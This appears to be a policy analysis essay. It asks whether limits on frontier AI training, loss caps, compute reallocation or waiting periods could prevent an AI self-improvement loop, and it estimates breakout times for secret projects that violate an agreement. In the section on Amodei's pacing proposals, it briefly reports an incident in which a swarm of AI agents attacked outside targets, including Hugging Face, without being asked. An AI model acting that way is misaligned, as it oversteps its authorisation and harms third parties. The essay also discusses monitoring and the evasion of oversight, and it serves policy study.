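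One problem with extending this argument to an intelligence explosion is that the small gains depended on other people's research. METR credits a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries. One record's 30% gain came mainly from adopting a sophisticated new library that somebody else had written. As the supply of such imports shrank, contestants had to invent more. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones. Deep ideas can also create new opportunities for small ones, so agents without deep ideas may eventually run out of small ones.

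The other problem is that copies of the same model tend to find the same things. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent in early 2026 could replace between a week and a month of human work on a well-studied program, but that running it twice would not double the benefit. A thousand people who download K3 might therefore add much less than a thousand times what one could. Different scaffolds and further training would make their agents more varied, but nobody has measured by how much.

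Small gains could still make a public model considerably more useful, and each new release would give agents new improvements to find. For the process to sustain itself between releases, some of those gains would have to help the agents find improvements they couldn't find before. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each generation would have to improve the next by more than the previous generation had improved it.

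The most direct way to try this with K3 would be to have its agents look for better training methods, use the best ones to train K3 further, and measure whether the new version finds more improvements for the same money. AIDE² came closest to this, but it did not change the model's weights.

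## What a limit on frontier training would have to cover

If nobody can raise Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro to the automation threshold by working on the published weights, a limit on frontier training could keep a loop from starting, but only if the right developers obeyed it. The limit might also have to cover models laboratories have already trained.

The timelines below start in January 2027 and measure ability in months of progress at the frontier's 2026 pace. The public lag is the middle of the range estimated earlier, and the last two figures are invented for illustration.

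| Level of ability in January 2027 | Distance from the best model on sale |
|---|---|
| Best public model | 6 months behind |
| Strongest unreleased model | 3 months ahead |
| Automation threshold | 6 months ahead |

### If every developer stops

If all developers, open and closed, agreed to train nothing stronger than the strongest existing model, open-weight developers, who are nine months behind, would keep improving their models until they caught up. By October 2027, anyone could download a model as good as the best one the laboratories had in January. Public models would then stop improving, three months short of the threshold, for as long as the agreement lasted and nobody found a much cheaper way to train.

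The argument for limits holds in this case, but the common level matters a lot. The public starts twelve months below the threshold and ends only three months below it. If better scaffolds and further training added more than three months of progress, the agreement would permit the loop it was meant to prevent. A lower limit, at the level of the best public model, would keep the whole twelve-month margin, but the laboratories would still own models above the limit, and the agreement would need rules for those.

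### If only the leaders stop

Now imagine that the leading closed laboratories stop in January 2027 and the open-weight developers do not. The time until the public has a model above the threshold depends on how fast the open-weight developers can move on their own:

| Pace of open-weight developers | They match the best model on sale in January 2027 | They match the leaders' unreleased models | They reach the threshold |
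|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the 2026 frontier | July 2027 | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| Half | January 2028 | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| A quarter | January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2031 |

So the limit fails within one to four years, or sooner if the threshold is closer than assumed. An open-weight developer could also start a loop in its own data centre before publishing anything.

The slower rows are plausible. Open-weight developers have fewer chips, and they may learn a good deal from the outputs of closed models, which would stop improving under the limit. But their own models would increasingly help with their research.

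The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, it estimates that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time to reach the current frontier. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, though Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer.

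### If laboratories keep using what they have

A ban only on new training runs would still let each laboratory use its best unreleased model for research. Anthropic's recently published charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI relies heavily on agents. In September it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, on the same day that its chief scientist called for an industry slowdown (Constantin, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, 2026).

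During 2027, the laboratories' agents would keep writing faster kernels, improving scaffolds and designing training methods. The kernels and scaffolds would help at once, because they make an existing model cheaper to run or more useful without changing its weights. If the unreleased models were already above the threshold, these gains might be enough to accelerate research for a while. The acceleration would probably level off as the agents ran out of improvements they could find, but nobody has tested this with a model that strong.

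The new training methods would accumulate unused. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a laboratory that resumed training after two years would need a ninth as much. If AI doubled the pace of that research, the laboratory would need an eighty-first. The first company to resume could go straight past the threshold.

That calculation probably understates what a ban would achieve. Some of the largest known gains from new methods appeared only in large training runs, which a ban would prevent. Laboratories would have to guess which of their discoveries worked at scale.

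Whether a training ban would prevent a loop in this case depends mostly on how strong the unreleased models are. METR found that Anthropic's AI still mainly helped people, which suggests that it was below the threshold. But METR finished in October, and the strongest model in Anthropic's charts dates from November.

### A ban measured in operations

MIRI's draft agreement is the most complete plan for stopping frontier training worldwide. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. On the assumptions used earlier, training a new model like K3 would take about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, almost 20 times the limit.

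Scher and colleagues want to preserve the use of current AI, so their draft limits new training and does not try to recall K3 or any other existing model. But it would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

This rule would greatly restrict what a downloader could do with K3. The model runs on 16 H200s, which calculate about as fast as 16 H100s and have more memory. A private group could therefore run one copy but would have no chips left for experiments. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to let inspectors check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

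Under these thresholds, private groups could train smaller models without asking anyone, but would need a monitored facility to work on K3's weights. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^22 operations take about 7,000 hours of H100 time, or 18 days on 16 chips. That is enough computation to give K3 about 16 billion more tokens of ordinary training, but training a model needs several times as much memory as running it, so 16 chips would not have enough memory. Two of the three OpenRSI sample tasks would exceed 10^22 operations if their chips ran at the same speed.

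Limiting computation does not help for long if researchers keep finding ways to get more from it, so the draft also restricts research. It would ban work on more capable general AI and work that could defeat the monitoring, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

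The research ban is the draft's main protection against laboratories that keep using their best models, but it is hard to enforce. A data centre where agents design training methods might look to an inspector much like one that serves customers, because both run existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their draft concentrates on training, and they say controls on running models would be more invasive.

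The draft therefore works only if both unreleased and public models are below the threshold. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan was technically sufficient but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Their examples of near-frontier models were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both much weaker than K3.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A developer could instead limit how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability p to the word fragment that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −log p. Its pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text it has not seen, so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so limiting one also limits the other.

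In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss as the shared measure for their safety standards. Benchmarks become outdated within months, while loss has remained a good guide to raw ability. On OpenAI's own test text, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), Pachocki sees transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerging below 0.8.

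A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on operations. When training methods improve, a developer can build a stronger model without exceeding a fixed number of operations. Under a loss limit, the developer would only reach the limit sooner.

Such a limit could also constrain developers soon after it is set. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, developers would reach a limit set 0.04 below their best model's loss in about three months, compared with almost two years at the old rate.

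The strongest criticism is still that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used to show how much this omission matters. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
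| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher on capability. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. The gain was smaller at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

Kaplan adds that a loss limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Developers can also shift their measured loss by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. Because each company uses its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

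Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss is hard to compare across laboratories and leaves out progress after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think the comparison problem is easy to solve, because a third party could build a shared test. They worry more about progress after pretraining. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. Such a researcher could probably build smarter AI despite the limit.

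Larsen and colleagues also expect unused methods to accumulate, as they would if laboratories kept using their models. Someone could leak or steal these methods, or a company could abandon the limit and almost immediately reach the point it would have reached without it. They support the proposal anyway. They think a temporary delay is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and that a first standard could be expanded. They would like it to include limits on research into pretraining methods.

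A shared test would be unusually easy to apply to public models, because anyone with the weights can measure the loss. But they could only find out whether an open-weight developer had passed the limit after the model was released, when nobody could take it back.

Kaplan's alternative is to combine measures of a model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. The speed-up is the most relevant of these to a feedback loop but also the hardest to measure, as the dispute over Anthropic's factor of two showed.

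### Moving compute away from capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting research directly, by capping how much of a company's computing goes into it. Each company would log everything its chips do and sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of this. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.

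The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "everything else" category. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not work against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could still keep the error to about 6%.

In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and more than half goes to serving customers. Running a model for research counts towards the 20%, so the cap, unlike a training ban or a loss limit, would apply to unreleased models as well as new ones.

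A cap on the share of a company's computing used for research would slow a loop but not prevent one. In the simple model of fully automated research, a laboratory with 20% of the company's chips instead of 66% takes 3.3 times as long over every doubling of software efficiency. If r = 1.3 and the first doubling takes 12 months at 66%, five doublings would take about 12 years at 20% instead of under four, though each would still be shorter than the last. The cap would also loosen as the company bought more chips. If its total computing grew 3.3-fold, the laboratory would have as much computing as it had before the cap.

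The effect would be smaller while people still do much of the work. If the pace of research scales with computing to the power of 0.45 (the counterpart of the 0.55 used earlier for labour), the same cut would slow research to about 58% of its former pace.

Companies might accept this more readily than a ban, since they could use the freed chips to earn money. But they could also move the chips back to research overnight, which Larsen and colleagues list as the proposal's version of the build-up problem.

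### Amodei's call for pacing

The most prominent call for restraint has come from a company that would have to obey it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposes slowing down without halting. It has three steps:

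1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. On this view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With current models, researchers can see in practice what can go wrong.

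A second essay in November turned the idea into principles for legislation. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) says the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as public releases. Companies would also have to meet safety and security requirements before training or deploying models above certain levels of ability.

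The newest idea is a waiting period before a company can use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety and security teams can use a new model from the first day.

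A waiting period interrupts the step that makes a feedback loop accelerate, in which each new system starts work on its successor. But research continues with the previous model, which is usually only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The exact delays depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, but both are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants to gain.

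Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait for each generation. Even if an intelligence explosion took six more generations of Claude, as Häggström optimistically assumes, the waits would total only 84 days.

The proposals differ most in whether they affect research with existing models and in whom they would bind:

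| Limit | Effect on new, stronger models | Effect on research with existing models | Who would have to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10^24 operations | Stops them | Bans some research, but is hard to enforce | Every country, under pressure if necessary |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Stops better pretraining but not reinforcement learning | None | Developers that agree |
| Less compute for capabilities research | Slows them | Slows it | Companies that accept audits |
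| Waiting period | Delays their use in research | None once the wait is over | Companies at or near the frontier |

Only MIRI's draft seriously addresses open-weight developers who continue after the leaders stop, and only compute reallocation directly limits what a laboratory can do with an unreleased model. Preventing a loop in all three cases would probably require combining the two in some way, with the cap set as a fixed amount of computing instead of a share.

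### If restraint hands the lead to others

The usual objection is that if one developer slows down, a less careful one will build more powerful AI first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks losing. American laboratories and officials fear that stopping would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models are catching up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly agrees. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

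The objection is strongest against a limit that applies only to the leading developers. If the open-weight developers reach the threshold in 2028 or 2029 anyway, the limit will have changed who reaches it, possibly for the worse.

One reply is that leaders can slow down and still stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than their lead. Amodei favours this, along with tighter export controls on chips to keep rivals behind. But Amodei estimates, according to Parekh, that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A delay of one or two years would use up that lead unless the controls slowed Chinese developers a great deal or China agreed to slow down too.

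Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause of a month or two would by then have shortened the American lead but not eliminated it.

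More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asks Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They say competition is too intense for any one laboratory to slow down alone, so they want a binding agreement. Opponents of a slowdown cite the same prisoner's dilemma as a reason not to try.

The objection also assumes that the first side to reach an intelligence explosion would benefit from it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, compares such an explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If the winner could not control the result, finishing first would be nearly as bad as finishing second, and each side would have a selfish reason to stop once it believed the other would. If the winner could control it, each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. Governments disagree about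 whether the winner could keep control, and an agreement would be much easier to reach if research on alignment and control could settle that question.

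## How long the threshold would stay out of public reach

Even a limit that every developer obeys gets weaker with time. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computation, so if only a giant data centre could train a model above the automation threshold in 2027, an ordinary company might be able to train one a few years later. How long a limit stays useful depends on how fast the required computation falls, and on whether the limit would slow that fall.

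### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The simplest method is to pick a fixed result and track how much computation it takes to match it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less computation, which means the computation needed fell about 1.7-fold a year.

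This method needs a test that stays useful for years, and tests of language models wear out quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related a model's ability C to its training computation F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the ability a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

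e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The weak step is the estimate of k, which is based on only four models per generation. If extra computation adds little ability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The first two Llama generations imply yearly falls of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Their range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

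Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares this result with an influential 2024 estimate of threefold a year and its own best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting that assumption might make the estimate much lower. Developers also publish too little about the computation they use after pretraining for anyone to properly measure progress in reinforcement learning. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but threefold or tenfold would fit the evidence about as well.

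### From sixfold a year to a date

If the required computation falls by a factor g each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor M is

ln M / ln g years

At a rate of sixfold a year, a tenfold fall takes about 15 months and a hundredfold fall about 31 months. If restraint halved the pace of research, the yearly factor would drop to the square root of six, or about 2.4, because two years of work would bring what one year brings now. A hundredfold fall would then take a little over five years.

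| Yearly fall in computation | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 68 months | 136 months |
| 2.4-fold | 32 | 63 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 31 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 24 |
| 50-fold | 7 | 14 |

Suppose a model just above the automation threshold would take 10^27 operations to train in January 2027. This invented figure is about 50 times the earlier estimate for Kimi K3. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, or one-eightieth of the operations needed. If the number needed falls sixfold a year, the owner of those chips could train such a model in a year-long run starting in mid-2029. If it falls 2.4-fold a year, the run could start in early 2032.

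The date depends less on the starting figure than on the yearly factor, because the yearly factor's effect compounds. If the threshold model needed 10^28 operations instead, the date would move by only 15 months at the faster rate and 32 months at the slower one.

Cheaper chips would bring both dates forward. Hernandez and Brown point out that gains in hardware and in algorithms multiply. They put Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, at 11-fold over seven years, or about 1.4-fold a year. If the price of an operation fell at that rate, the shorter estimate for a hundredfold fall in the cost of training would drop from 31 months to 26, and the longer one from more than five years to under four. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) also attributes falling training costs to both trends, but cautions that money for chips doesn't guarantee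 a powerful model, because large training runs also require skilled researchers.

### If the large laboratories stop

These dates are based on the assumption that efficiency would keep improving after the developers responsible for much of the improvement stopped scaling up. The estimates come from years when training runs were growing quickly. Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but acknowledge that they lack the data to test this.

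Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from better algorithms often depend on the scale of training. For small models, they could account for gains of at most about 1.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. For models as large as the biggest of 2023, they extrapolated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the same period, or about 2.1-fold a year. They suggest that growing computing budgets may have driven much of the measured progress. If so, a limit on training would slow algorithmic progress too.

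Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that caps on computation alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation and hardware each took to develop. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s.

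The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measure gains. A cap that allowed half of the innovations could still block most of the improvement if most of it came from a few large-scale innovations. Barnett also found that the resources behind the most demanding innovations have doubled every year, so a cap might block more of the next 36 innovations than of the last 36. But eight H100s is only half of what MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring.

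In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) doubts that scale has distorted the companies' own measurements much. He guesses that they compare new methods with old ones every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so the measured gains should mostly reflect better methods. If so, a laboratory could keep improving at close to its present pace without larger training runs. The argument applies to companies that already have huge clusters, and is little help in predicting what a group with 1,000 chips could discover. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would test his argument.

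Much of the progress may also have come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, compared models and datasets from GPT-2's time with much newer ones and found that better data explained most of the gain. The paper adds that it would be naive to conclude that work on models mattered little. Epoch AI's essay suggests that data and scale both played a large part. It notes that models had recently kept improving without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

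Since laboratories can keep their data private, their own costs could fall sixfold a year while those of outsiders fell more slowly.

How fast training costs fall also depends heavily on what the laboratories stop doing. If they stopped large training runs but kept working on methods, the cost of a later run could keep falling at about the present rate. If they stopped the research too, progress would depend on universities, open-weight developers and others still working, and a rate of 2.4-fold a year or less seems plausible. No major field of AI has ever lost its largest developers, so past data can't settle the figure.

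Recent progress may also have been faster than any of these estimates, since estimates that rely on data up to 2025 would miss any recent acceleration. In 2026, Cotra and Denain found a sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but this could come from bigger training runs as well as better methods, so it does not measure algorithmic efficiency.

### Training below 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many had used far fewer and that people tend to overestimate the figure, 凤凰网 reported. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take 69 million H100-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do that in under ten months, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour.

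The disclosure worried some people who want an international agreement, because most such plans rely on monitoring large clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called it "really bad news" for those plans. The main example was Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 and publish all AI research in the meantime. As backslashN understood it, publishing would be safe because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use the results. That protection is weaker if small clusters are enough to use them. The user suggested that unmonitored computing might soon be dangerous, or might be already, but hoped that this was a misunderstanding.

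Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov supposed that Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 and that methods found since then had made training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would then take about 10^26 operations, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. These are an outsider's guesses, and the disclosure had just led Nesov to halve an earlier estimate of the computing used to train the Opus 4 models.

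Nesov's correction is fair, but it adds little time. At sixfold a year, a threefold difference in computation disappears in a little over seven months. Even at 2.4-fold a year, it lasts only 15 months. A third user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

The figure can also make frontier training look easier than it is, because it covers the training of a finished model but not the experiments that led to it. A group with Anthropic's methods and data might need 10^26 operations, but one that had to develop its own would need far more. Inspectors could also watch for smaller runs. MIRI's draft limit of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower, so a run of the disclosed size would still exceed it. But if the operations needed to train a given model fall sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 today would fit under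 that limit in about 31 months.

### Breakout time

Arms-control experts use the term "breakout time" for the time a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to break an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In an AI agreement, breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until the violator reaches a dangerous level, here the automation threshold. Other countries have to notice the violation and stop it within that time.

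Better methods shorten this time even if the violator never gets another chip. The table uses the invented threshold of 10^27 operations and a violator with 10,000 H100s. It includes only the time needed for the final training run.

| Violation starts | Methods improve sixfold a year | Methods improve 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 95 months | 95 months |
| January 2028 | 16 | 40 |
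| January 2029 | 2.6 | 17 |
| January 2030 | 0.4 | 7 |

If governments needed a year to discover and stop a violation, the agreement would lose its safety margin after about 14 months at the faster rate and 28 months at the slower one.

A real violator would also need time to assemble chips, prepare data and run experiments, which would lengthen all of these figures. But a public model could shorten them by doing some of the research, and its weights might be a better starting point than a new model. AI differs from uranium in this respect, since a partly enriched stock of uranium does not help anyone enrich the rest.

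Access to a stronger model would shorten breakout time even more. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its abilities with about 3% of the computation. If one company trained a model above the threshold and let people use it, others could probably copy much of its ability with a fraction of the original computation.

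The size of a violator's cluster also matters, and hidden clusters could be large. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one reader cites a median estimate that a secret project could have chips equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, not accounting for the chance of detection. That many chips could perform 10^27 operations in about 19 days. Governments would have to find such a project's chips before training began, because they would have hardly any time to respond afterwards.

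An agreement could adapt to shrinking breakout times by lowering its limits whenever a better method became public. It would also need a margin for error. If estimates of the yearly fall range from 2-fold to 50-fold, a breakout time that officials believe is three years could turn out to be one year.

### Limiting research, or limiting chips

Limiting chips and slowing research both lengthen breakout time. Cutting a violator's chips to a tenth makes the training run take ten times as long, whenever it starts. If better methods reduce the compute needed sixfold a year, they cancel that gain in 15 months. Slowing research delays every later reduction in the compute needed, so the benefit grows the longer the slowdown lasts, but it doesn't affect methods that people already know.

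Restricting computing is one way to slow research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for the extra chips lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. By the earlier arithmetic, the research speed-up from AI would be under 1.35 instead of about 1.7. If chips contributed that much, taking some away from research should slow it noticeably. Anthropic has not published enough about its research computing for outsiders to check this.

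Hardware is easier to control than ideas. Researchers can take a method out of a laboratory in an email or in their memory, but a large cluster needs buildings, power and chips that very few factories can make. Those factories depend on lithography machines from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. Governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips through a few firms. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, scarcer computing would also slow the discovery of new methods. But existing chips would keep working, and current clusters are large enough for many runs of 10^26 operations. Halting production would also affect weather forecasting, medical research and other fields that use the same chips.

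Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to hardware. Developers would get most of their progress from additional chips, while an agreement tightly limited new methods. The argument is that methods spread to secret projects but computing power doesn't. The risk is that if the agreement collapsed, the world would have far more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers a collapse a bigger and more neglected danger than secret projects. It therefore recommends that countries prepare for "mutually assured compute destruction", so that each could destroy the others' chips. Depending on that would be frightening, but it does address the problem that a ban on methods becomes harder to enforce once anyone breaks it.

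Limits on research also have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It could also help authoritarian governments, though the researchers think the present course helps those governments more. The researchers consider these drawbacks worth accepting, potentially for decades. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely, or expects large medical benefits from AI soon, could reasonably disagree.

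The limit would also become harder to enforce over time if research continued. If methods became a hundred times more efficient, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^22 to give the same protection. At the prices used earlier, 10^22 operations cost about $14,000, so inspectors would have to watch ordinary university projects as well as a few large companies.
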